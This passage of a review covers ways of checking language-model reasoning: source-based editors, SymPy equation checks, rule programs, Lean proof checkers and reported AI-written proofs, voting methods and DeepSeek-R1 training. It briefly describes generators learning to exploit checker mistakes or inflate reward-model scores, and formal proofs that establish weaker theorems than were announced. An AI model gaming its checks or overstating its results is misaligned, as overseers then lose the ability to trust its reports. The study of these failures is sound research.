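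Repairs can also change what an answer was meant to say, so judging editors only by agreement with the source can favor the worse one. Huang compares RARR with an older editor, EFEC, on the same drafts and evidence. On one set of factual questions, EFEC raised the share of the text that the evidence supported by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's original intent in only 16% of cases. RARR raised support by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

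One partial remedy is to tell the model where each passage came from, so that it can give more weight to better sources. In an experiment that Huang cites, keeping these labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. The labels also let a reader who doubts an answer check the passage, whereas a step checker's score gives the reader nothing comparable to inspect.

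Sources can also be missing. Kwon and colleagues removed one passage needed to answer each question and trained the checker to recognize the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% when the generators had to answer from the incomplete passages, and 85.8% when the system ran the query and added the top three results. The result is encouraging, but the experiment guaranteed that one specific passage was missing, and the team says it did not aim to solve open-ended search.

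The team also found that for 3% to 14% of the questions in the original datasets, the passages did not fully support any line of reasoning to the accepted answer. They removed these questions before testing, so their accuracy figures cover only questions for which the evidence is available. Someone using the system on ordinary documents would not know which questions to remove.

### Testing equations as they appear

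Calculations avoid the problem of unreliable sources, because a computer can test an equation directly. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, do this while the generator is writing ordinary mathematical prose. Their system works as follows:

1. As text arrives, a program searches it for completed equations. It splits a line such as $a=b=c$ into two claims, $a=b$ and $b=c$.
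2. The program discards equations that it can't sensibly test. These include definitions such as $x=\theta/A$, and equations with different unknowns on each side, such as $x^2+2x+1=0$, which usually states a condition to solve.
3. A computer algebra system, SymPy, evaluates both sides. If the equation contains unknowns, it substitutes sample values and compares the results. For $(x+2)^2=x^2+4$, substituting $x=1$ gives 9 on the left and 5 on the right.
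4. If the two sides disagree, the system stops the generator and deletes everything after the faulty line. The line itself stays.
5. The system adds a short remark in the generator's own voice, saying that the line above is wrong and giving the two values. The generator continues from there.

The remark doesn't contain the correct result, so the generator has to find the mistake itself. The system makes at most three such corrections per question. If SymPy can't evaluate an equation or runs out of time, the generator carries on. Checking for agreement at the sample values is a strong test for most slips in algebra, though agreement doesn't prove that an equation holds.

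The checks run on an ordinary processor (CPU) and the generator runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so they don't compete for hardware. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds. The generator keeps writing during a check but rarely gets far ahead. On average, the system deleted 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer, depending on the model.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three generators on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems from the ASyMOB set. Each generator attempted every problem five times with the checker and five times without.

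| Generator | Accuracy without checker | Accuracy with checker | Share of answers flagged | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53–55% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41–42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 points, and answers became 6% to 7% longer. The last two columns help explain the gains. The team ran the same test on the unchecked answers afterwards, without changing them, to see which ones the system would have flagged. Flagged answers were 6.0 to 10.2 points more accurate with the checker, while accuracy on unflagged answers barely changed, as one would expect if the corrections caused the improvement. For Qwen3-30B, a gain of 10.2 points on about 54% of answers works out at 5.5 points overall, close to the measured 5.6.

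The gains were largest on problems that a generator could solve some of the time. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's improvement came from problems it had solved in one to three of four other attempts. Pointing out a faulty line helps little when the problem is beyond the model's ability.

Coverage limits the method more than speed does. Depending on the model, 22% to 72% of the wrong answers given without the checker contained an equation that the test would flag. Of these flagged wrong answers, 21% to 51% became correct when the model ran with the checker. Some would probably have come out right on a second attempt anyway, so the gain among all flagged answers is a better measure of the benefit. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a checker provides better feedback, but the system still has to work out where the error began and how far to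 go back.

Many of the flags also seem to have been unnecessary. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of answers wrong, yet the test flagged more than half of its answers. At least 15% of its answers must therefore have been correct despite containing a flagged equation. Some of these flags presumably caught real slips that the model later fixed, and others were false alarms. A false alarm can occur when an equation holds only under a condition in the question. For example, $\sqrt{x^2}=x$ is correct if the question says that $x$ is positive, but it fails if the program tries $x=-3$.

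The checker evaluates each equation without the question or the earlier steps. Like the calculator in the bakery example, it would catch 144 − 89 = 65 but accept any correct calculation, even one that is wrong for the problem. It also misses mistakes that the generator states only in words.

### Turning rules into programs

Many tasks involve few equations but have clear rules. A shop's customer-service agent may have to refund an order to the card used to buy it, and a path through a maze can't cross a wall. A program can check whether rules like these were followed if it has definite inputs, but a reasoning chain mixes decisions with guesses, plans and second thoughts.

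*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gets the inputs for its checks by forking the generator. At intervals, the system copies the text so far into a separate run of the same model and prompts that run for the current state, such as the moves made in a maze, while the original run keeps writing. Programs then check the extracted values and return true, false or unknown. If a program returns false, the system deletes everything written since the fork, adds an explanation of the violation and resumes from that point. After five failed corrections, it outputs "No solution".

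Actions that change something outside the chain, such as refunds, are an exception. Deleting text doesn't undo them, so the agent has to wait until the programs have approved them. The system can also skip the fork for these actions, because the agent issues them in a fixed format that a simple program can read.

Bhat and colleagues gave policy documents to a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had it write a checking program for each rule. In their online shop example, the program runs before the agent cancels an order and compares the account that paid with the account due to receive the refund. In a stricter version, the model also writes each rule as a formal statement in Lean and proves that the program follows it exactly. A person then needs to check only the formal statement against the original policy.

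The best-known result comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Its telecom section has 114 tasks, such as restoring a customer's mobile data. With Qwen3-30B as the agent and all the customer's information available from the start, the average score rose from 32% to 87%, but the policy document accounts for a small part of that increase.

| Checks in use | Average score |
|---|---|
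| None | 32.2% |
| Rules from the policy document | 42.1% |
| The same, plus rules drawn from earlier runs | 71.1% |
| The same, plus a check that the agent did everything the customer needed | 87.7% |

The largest increase came after the team studied some of the agent's runs and added rules that the document lacked or misstated. For example, the document allowed the agent to add at most 2 GB of data, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. The 87.7% shows what programs can do when their rules are nearly complete. A company with only its written policy would probably get a result closer to the second row, at least at first. The final check relies on a small language model that reads the request and lists the actions the agent should take. The version with Lean proofs scored 83.8%.

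State extraction can introduce errors. If the forked model extracts the wrong position in the maze, the program will apply the rule to that position and may miss a violation or reject a legal move. Bhat and colleagues found few such errors in their tests. Of about 12,000 states extracted from maze problems, 5 were wrong and 15 were missing. They found no errors in 14,587 agent actions, which a program read directly, or in 398 values that a small model extracted from customers' messages. Errors may be more common where the state is harder to describe than a position on a grid.

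The team also worked out when extraction errors would do more harm than good. In their model, a chain is either compliant with the rules or not. Let $a$ be the probability that a compliant chain is still compliant one step later, and $b$ the probability that a non-compliant chain has become compliant. In the long run, the probability that the chain is compliant at any given step is

$$\frac{b}{1-a+b}.$$

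Without a checker, $a=1-\delta$ and $b=\gamma$, where $\delta$ is the chance of a new violation and $\gamma$ is the chance that the generator recovers unaided. With a checker,

$$a=(1-f)(1-\delta)+fs, \qquad b=cr+(1-c)\gamma.$$

Here $f$ is the probability of a false alarm on a compliant chain, and $s$ is the probability that the chain stays compliant after one. The checker catches a violation with probability $c$, and its feedback then repairs the chain with probability $r$. (The letters differ from those in the paper.)

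If extraction errors only cause missed violations, $f$ is zero and $a$ doesn't change. The checker can't lower compliance as long as its feedback repairs violations at least as often as the generator does by itself. False alarms make the outcome less certain. Suppose $\delta=0.1$, $f=0.2$, $s=0.5$, $c=0.8$ and $r=0.6$. The checker raises long-run compliance from 17% to 73% if the generator recovers unaided 2% of the time, but lowers it from 83% to 76% if the generator recovers unaided half the time. The value of an imperfect checker therefore depends partly on how well generators correct themselves, which is one of the disputed questions.

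Bhat and colleagues observed no unaided recovery and no checker errors for two telecom rules that they could verify from the logs. Compliance with those rules rose from 62% to 100%.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee of any tool discussed here. In Lean, a person or model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference against the rules of logic, a few axioms and results it has already accepted. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Lean also reports where a proof fails, so a model can repair a bad step before building on it.

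This guarantee became much more important in the autumn of 2026, when AI systems began to prove famous open conjectures. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart in late November, both with formal versions. The theorem concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. According to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude wrote a 70-page paper and a Lean version of roughly 73,000 lines. Anthropic also released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month. *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that it is 17.4 million lines long and that six checkers accepted it. A kernel can test every line of a proof that is too long for people to realistically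 read.

Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant to prove. Small differences in definitions can matter. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 89 − 144 = 0. The proof is valid, but someone who doesn't know this convention would misunderstand what it establishes.

Larger mismatches also occur in practice. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. A second Novaknown article, *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), describes a similar problem with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in October that their models had disproved it, but OpenAI's formal proof covers a weaker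 theorem than the announcement. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared its formal proof with the printed one. These errors arise in the step between the formal statement and the claim in ordinary language, which Lean's kernel doesn't examine, so they don't mean that Lean accepted a faulty proof.

A careful reader can close much of this gap, as the invariant subspace problem shows. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space. It asks whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than a single point, into itself. On December 2, Anthropic released Claude's solution, which proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

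The kind of space matters because mathematicians had found counterexamples in Banach spaces decades earlier. A Hilbert space has both lengths and angles, while the more general Banach spaces need only lengths. A formal proof about the wrong kind of space could therefore pass every test in Lean and establish nothing new.

For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself expanded the definitions in the formal statement and confirmed that it refers to Hilbert spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof from scratch, found no placeholders standing in for missing arguments, and confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Three independently written kernels accepted the result, which makes it unlikely that a bug in one of them let an error through.

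The mathematician Terence Tao instead read the five-page paper line by line in a video lasting more than an hour. Lausson (2026), in *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience*, reports that Tao accepted the proof but remained wary of the computer verification. Reading a whole proof is practical only when it is short. For a very long one, a person can still focus on the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are usually much shorter.

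### Reasoning that has no checkable form

External checks work best in mathematics, programming and tasks with strict rules. Much other reasoning contains nothing a program can evaluate. For example, a model might conclude that a symptom probably has a harmless cause, that one historical explanation is more convincing than another, or that a business plan is too risky. Sources can confirm some of the facts behind these judgements, but usually not the weight the model gives each fact.

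Researchers have tried to extend formal checks to ordinary language. *LogicTrack* (2026) translates each step in a chain of reasoning into formal logic, tests it with a solver and backtracks at the first failure. The paper describes step-by-step checking of general reasoning in natural language as under-explored, because most earlier work dealt with highly structured problems. As with Lean, a model must translate each step, so the solver may test something different from what the original sentence meant.

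Vague rules cause similar trouble. Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen on AgentSafetyBench, which describes ways an agent can cause harm. One is using a tool before having the necessary information, but the description doesn't define what is necessary. The programs the team generated from these descriptions raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, but they also blocked useful actions in some tasks the agent could have completed safely. A program needs an exact condition even when the rule is vague, and here the conditions were sometimes too strict.

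Elimelech and colleagues suggest that generators could be trained to make more of their reasoning checkable. They compare this with chip design, where engineers add circuits solely to make faults easier to find. A generator could write out an intermediate equation that it doesn't strictly need, or state the assumption under which an equation holds. The same approach could apply to units in scientific calculations, totals in financial reports and types in computer code. It would let a program that needs little compute catch more calculation errors. Stating assumptions would also reduce false alarms, though the program still couldn't check whether those assumptions were true.

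## The case for comparing several independent reasoning paths

Comparing several attempts at the same problem requires neither the training that a step checker usually needs nor the source, rule or formal statement that an external check needs. Supporters argue that a problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so successful attempts agree with each other while failed ones reach different answers. In the bakery problem, for example, correct chains all end on 122 euros, while different mistakes lead to 128, 33 or 144. Disagreement is then a sign of error, even in subjects that have no checker.

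### Voting on the final answer

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 reasoning chains per question from one model and took a vote on the final answers. With Google's PaLM-540B as the generator, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% for a single chain to 74.4%. With a version of GPT-3, it rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. The best earlier result they list, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model paired with a trained checker of the same size. The generators differed, so these results are not a fair comparison of voting and checkers, but voting improved accuracy without any training.

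The team also tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM assigned to the chain. Accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes, because PaLM assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

The arithmetic of voting is simple if the chains are independent. Suppose each chain is right 70% of the time. The probability that at least three of five are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

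With 21 chains, the probability of a correct majority is about 97%. If the wrong answers scatter, the right answer can win the vote even when most chains are wrong. If 40% of chains reach the right answer and the rest split evenly among six wrong ones, for example, 40 chains should give the right answer about 16 votes and each wrong answer about 4. But if half of all chains reach the same wrong answer, that answer will probably win, and adding chains makes that more likely. Chains from one model often make the same mistakes, so the gain in practice is smaller than these figures suggest (a later section covers correlated votes).

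Voting also can't find an answer that no chain reaches. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, the smallest model in the 2022 experiments scored 0% with both one chain and 40. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two essays may agree without sharing a sentence, so voting on open-ended text requires some other measure of agreement.

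### Voting at every step

Long tasks create a further problem for voting on whole chains. By the survival formula, a generator that gets 1% of its steps wrong completes a thousand-step chain without error about once in 23,000 attempts, so there are almost no correct chains to agree with each other. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoid this by voting on each step before starting the next. Their system, MAKER, has three parts:

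1. It splits the task into single steps and handles each one in a separate call to the model. The call contains the instructions and the current state of the task, but none of the earlier reasoning.
2. It samples answers to the step until one answer has $k$ more votes than any other.
3. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, and samples again.

Suppose a sample is right with probability $p$, and all wrong samples support the same rival answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that elects the right answer contains $k$ more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote gives a mirror-image sequence that elects the rival. The first sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, and this ratio is the same for every such pair. The probability that the step comes out right is therefore

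$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The probability that all $s$ steps of a task come out right is the probability that one step comes out right, raised to the power $s$. The table gives the result for a million steps when each sample is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all million steps are right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
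| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more computation and increases the chance of success from 36% to 99%. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong step 99 times rarer, so the lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

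Voting is affordable only when each call covers few steps. Two replies agree only if they match on every step, so agreement becomes rare as calls cover more steps. At $p=0.99$, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that voting on blocks of a thousand steps would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single steps.

The team tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The generator was gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model, and the required lead was three votes. Each call returned a move and the resulting position, and two replies counted as the same vote only if both parts matched. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

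Replies of normal length were wrong about once in a thousand times, and at that rate the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive, so MAKER discarded any reply that reached 750 tokens. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding long and malformed replies helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which happened more often than it would if errors were independent.

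Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the published wrong replies, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and moved disk 13 onto a much smaller disk. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but wrote down different positions afterwards, so they counted as votes for different answers. Scattering the wrong votes in this way helped even on a step that was unusually hard for the model.

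The experiment tests whether a model can carry out a known procedure, and gives little evidence about whether it can find one. The instructions included a rule that determines every move: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve it. A short program could follow the same rule. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to study execution separately from planning. In a preliminary experiment, they also had the model divide up the work itself. With enough votes, this version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached about 95% on six-digit numbers.

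### Hard steps

The formula also shows that step voting fails when most samples make the same mistake. If a sample is right only 40% of the time and the wrong samples agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. One such step is enough to make the whole chain fail, even if the other steps are reliable.

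*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row, with one empty cell between the two colors, and the player has to swap the groups by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 for $n=13$, far fewer than for the Tower of Hanoi above. The instructions included the strategy, as in MAKER.

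The models were almost always right on most steps, but starting at $n=12$, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. It usually picked a legal move and then wrote down the new position incorrectly. In a long run of identical red checkers, it tended to leave one out.

Asking for several moves at once sometimes solved the problem. Pushkin and Abbé asked GPT-5.2 for eight moves in a row from different starting points, with $n=15$. The model got the hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

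Their method, LEAD, uses this effect. It samples the next step several times and accepts the result if all samples agree. If they disagree, it generates eight-move sequences from the current position and from the one before it. It rejects sequences that contradict moves it has already made. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote for its version of the disputed step, and voting continues until one version leads by three. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

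| Checkers per color | Moves | One sample per step | Voting on each step | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The results with GPT-5.2 suggest that hard steps matter more than length. Step voting solved 20% of runs at $n=13$, all of them at $n=14$ and none at $n=15$, while LEAD solved every run at all three sizes. Combining sequences from different starting points was essential, as o4-mini solved no runs at $n=13$ without it. The model solved 28% without the extra moves beyond the disputed step.

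LEAD used about four to five times as many tokens as step voting with o4-mini. It can also miss a hard step, because it looks ahead only when the first samples disagree. With GPT-5.2 at $n=17$, the samples agreed on a wrong position so often that the team increased the number of samples from 17 to 70. LEAD then succeeded in 80% of runs, using about 21 times as many tokens as step voting.

MAKER itself might still succeed on Checkers Jumping, because Pushkin and Abbé copied its voting rule but did not discard long or malformed replies. They also suspect that numbering the checkers would prevent many of the errors, since the models mainly struggled to copy long runs of the same letter. Still, a developer usually won't know in advance which steps will be hard for a model. The hard steps also differed between models, so drawing votes from more than one model might help.

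### Getting more from the same samples

Plain voting gives every chain the same weight, whether its reasoning is careful or careless. Two recent methods are meant to fix this, one by testing each chain's stability and the other by using a step checker.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each finished chain at 75% of its length and have the generator write a new ending. If the new ending reaches the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If the two answers differ, each gets a reduced vote, set to one eighth for the team's main efficiency results.

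This works because the new ending reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones with all five generators on all four benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-120B on a set of difficult science questions, it reproduced 66% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. The gap was smallest with a 9-billion-parameter model on the same questions, where it reproduced 45% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones.

The team proves how much this can help when there are only two possible answers. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a chain is right, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which right and wrong answers recur. When the two endings differ, both answers receive the same reduced vote, so these cases cancel out. With enough samples, the right answer wins if it recurs more often overall:

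$$\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

At rates of 66% and 22%, the generator needs to be right only about 25% of the time, while plain voting needs more than 50%. Real problems have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between problems, so 25% is only a rough guide.

In the experiments, this method achieved 99% of the improvement from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and up to 21 times fewer. It was less efficient than plain voting with one generator on AIME 2025, where single chains were already right 90% of the time, so reweighting could add little.

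A weakness of restarting late in a chain is that the new ending builds on any error in the part that remains. In the bakery chain, a cut after step 4 would keep the 65 rolls and the 39 euros, so the new ending would probably give 128 again. This may be why wrong answers generally recurred more often in mathematics than in science. Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may be more internally consistent, but they did not test this.

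The other method, from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), runs a step checker while the generator is still writing its chains and uses the scores to influence which chains it writes. A simpler way to combine a checker with voting is to let the generator finish all its chains and weight each vote by the checker's score, but this can't help if few of the chains are right.

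A step checker estimates the probability $V$ that each proposed step is correct. A second trained model estimates the probability $Q$ that the chain will reach the right answer from there. The system accepts the step with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ gives the two models more influence. If $\alpha=10$, a step with $V=0.99$ and $Q=0.98$ has a 74% chance of acceptance, and one with $V=0.9$ and $Q=0.8$ has a 4% chance. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five chains this way and takes an unweighted vote on their answers.

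The second score is useful because a step can be correct without making progress on the problem. A generator can restate the problem repeatedly and get a high score from the step checker each time.

The table shows average accuracy over five sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The generator was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and both scoring models were versions of a 7-billion-parameter step checker. The last column is the team's estimate of computation per problem, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

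| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Plain vote, 25 chains | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Vote weighted by the step checker, 25 chains | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Always keeping the steps the checker scores highest | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, 5 chains | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

In the fourth row, always keeping the highest-scoring steps did worse than writing a single chain with no checker, which shows the risk of trusting a checker too much. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute such failures to errors in the checker's scores, which this kind of search tends to amplify. Random acceptance keeps the chains more varied, so the final vote can still outweigh some of the checker's mistakes.

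Token counts alone understate the computation used by the method in the last row. It needed about as many tokens as plain voting but more than six times the computation, because the checker is larger than the generator. Plain voting with six times as many chains might have closed part of the accuracy gap, but probably not all of it, since going from 5 to 25 chains had raised its accuracy by only 3.2 points.

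### What voting can detect early

Voting on whole chains can't detect errors until at least some of the chains finish. Comparing them partway through is difficult because they may take different routes. If one solution to the bakery problem starts with the number of rolls and another starts with the morning's sales, their first steps will differ even though both are correct. MAKER and LEAD can compare single steps because every vote starts from the same position, or from one a move earlier, and the puzzle's strategy largely determines the next move. Most reasoning is harder to divide into steps that can be compared.

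One way around this is to make unfinished chains give an answer. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) interrupts 64 parallel chains every 500 tokens and prompts each for its best answer so far. On average, the eventual winning answer first takes the lead when the chains have reached 31% of the length of the longest one. But early leaders are often wrong, and no one can tell at that point whether the lead will last. The system therefore waits through a warm-up period, then drops chains whose answers repeatedly differ from the majority's and stops when the majority answer has been stable for long enough.

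With four Qwen3 models on three sets of competition problems, the system generated 22% to 26% fewer tokens than a full vote, and the longest chain was about a third shorter. Average accuracy changed little for three of the models and fell from 47.0% to 45.1% for the fourth. Without the warm-up, accuracy in a smaller test fell from 25.8% to 23.5%. The method mostly reaches the result of the full vote sooner. It doesn't identify the wrong step in a chain, and if the majority is wrong, it drops the correct chains.

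Repeated agreement within a single chain is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent chains. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) prompted a model for its current answer every 64 tokens as it worked through problems from MATH. When three answers in a row first agreed, the shared answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same chains were left to finish. They tested 3,520 stopping rules based on such agreement, and none saved tokens while keeping the loss of accuracy within the limits they had set in advance.

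Separate chains can make separate mistakes, while the answers to repeated prompts within one chain are all based on the same text. Many early answers are also just guesses that the prompt forces the model to make. When Mo and colleagues worded the question two ways at the same point in a chain, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16% in the final third.

For dropping bad chains early, a trained signal seems to work better than comparing the chains with each other. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) started 64 chains per problem, paused them after 2,048 tokens and kept the best eight. Their method, STOP, scores each partial chain with a small trained add-on that reads the generator's internal state. They compared it with several alternatives, including a rule based on text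 similarity between chains.

In all 20 combinations of generator and test, the chains that STOP kept were more accurate on average than the full set. The similarity rule achieved this in nine, about what one would expect from dropping chains at random. With GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, average accuracy rose from 71.0% to 75.4% with STOP and fell to 69.2% with the similarity rule. STOP also used 72% fewer tokens in that setting than finishing all 64 chains. But Bi and colleagues had to train STOP's add-on with partial chains, which they labeled by sampling up to 32 continuations of each, so STOP lacks voting's main advantage of needing no training.

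## The case for one chain that corrects itself

Step checkers, external checks and voting supplement the generator with a second model, a program or more chains. Some researchers think a well-trained generator can manage without them. If it learns to check its own work, it can notice that the 65 in the bakery chain is wrong, recompute 144 − 89 and continue with 55 in the same text. Developers then need to check only final answers, and only during training.

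A generator that reliably corrected its own mistakes would be simpler to run than any of the systems above. It could use many tokens on a hard step and few on an easy one, and nobody would have to define what counts as a step. The chance that a long chain ends correctly also doesn't depend on which component fixes the mistakes, so a generator that fixes 80% of its own does as well as one whose step checker catches 80%.

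### Training on final answers

The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which describes its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The simpler of its two models, R1-Zero, started from a base model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each round of training worked as follows:

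1. The model wrote 16 chains for each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. A program scored each chain. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with an answer key. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. A second reward went to chains that kept the reasoning and the answer in separate, marked sections. Nothing scored the reasoning itself.
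3. The system compared each chain's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other chains for the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}.$$

4. Training raised the probability of the tokens in chains with a positive $A_i$ and lowered it for chains with a negative one. Two limits kept the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose 4 of the 16 chains for the bakery problem end on 122 euros and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. (The format reward cancels out if every chain follows the format.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the normalized reward is 1.73 for each correct chain and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 chains are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question.

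This method can teach self-correction without any examples of it. A chain that writes 65, adds "Wait, let me check that", recomputes the figure and ends on 122 gets the reward, while a chain that builds on the 65 usually doesn't. Over 10,400 rounds and about 5.3 million chains, patterns that lead to right answers become more common. But the reward applies to the whole chain, so it also makes the original error slightly more likely, and a chain whose two errors cancel out still gets the full reward.

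R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common after about round 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a chain. Word counts don't show whether the model corrected anything, so the gain in accuracy is more convincing evidence. But voting over several chains raised accuracy further, to 86.7%, so the model's own checking still left errors that comparing chains could remove.

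The base model may also have picked up some self-checking from the web. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in its web data, so it repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. The gain therefore seems to come at least partly from the training itself, but the training needs a capable model to start from. Two of DeepSeek's own smaller models did not improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their chains grew longer.

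### Why DeepSeek dropped step checkers

DeepSeek tried step checkers early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a generator that trains against a checker model "inevitably" learns to exploit the checker's mistakes (a later section covers this). Retraining the checker takes more computing power and complicates training.

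The second reason fits *PRO-Step*'s finding that two models barely agreed when they labeled reasoning steps. The third reason also applies to answer checkers that are models, and DeepSeek avoided both model-based step checkers and model-based answer checkers when it trained R1-Zero.

However, all three reasons are mainly about training. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper accepts that step checkers are good at ranking finished solutions and can help guide a search. It also says that DeepSeek's failure with step checkers doesn't rule out using them to produce good reasoning models, and it gives no figures for the failed attempts. DeepSeek showed that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without a step checker, but not whether the finished model would benefit from one.

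DeepSeek's method also relies on a checker, but during training rather than use. According to the paper, the method needs a reliable verifier, hard questions and enough computing power. Such a verifier is difficult to build for tasks like writing. For R1, its more general model, DeepSeek used trained models to score how helpful and safe the answers were, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, because longer training with these scores risked teaching R1 to raise them without improving its answers. The evidence for self-correction is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming, where external checks also work best.

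### What single agents can now finish

Competition problems are short compared with most professional work. If generators left many of their errors in place, they should fail badly on longer tasks. The nonprofit METR has measured how long a task they can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

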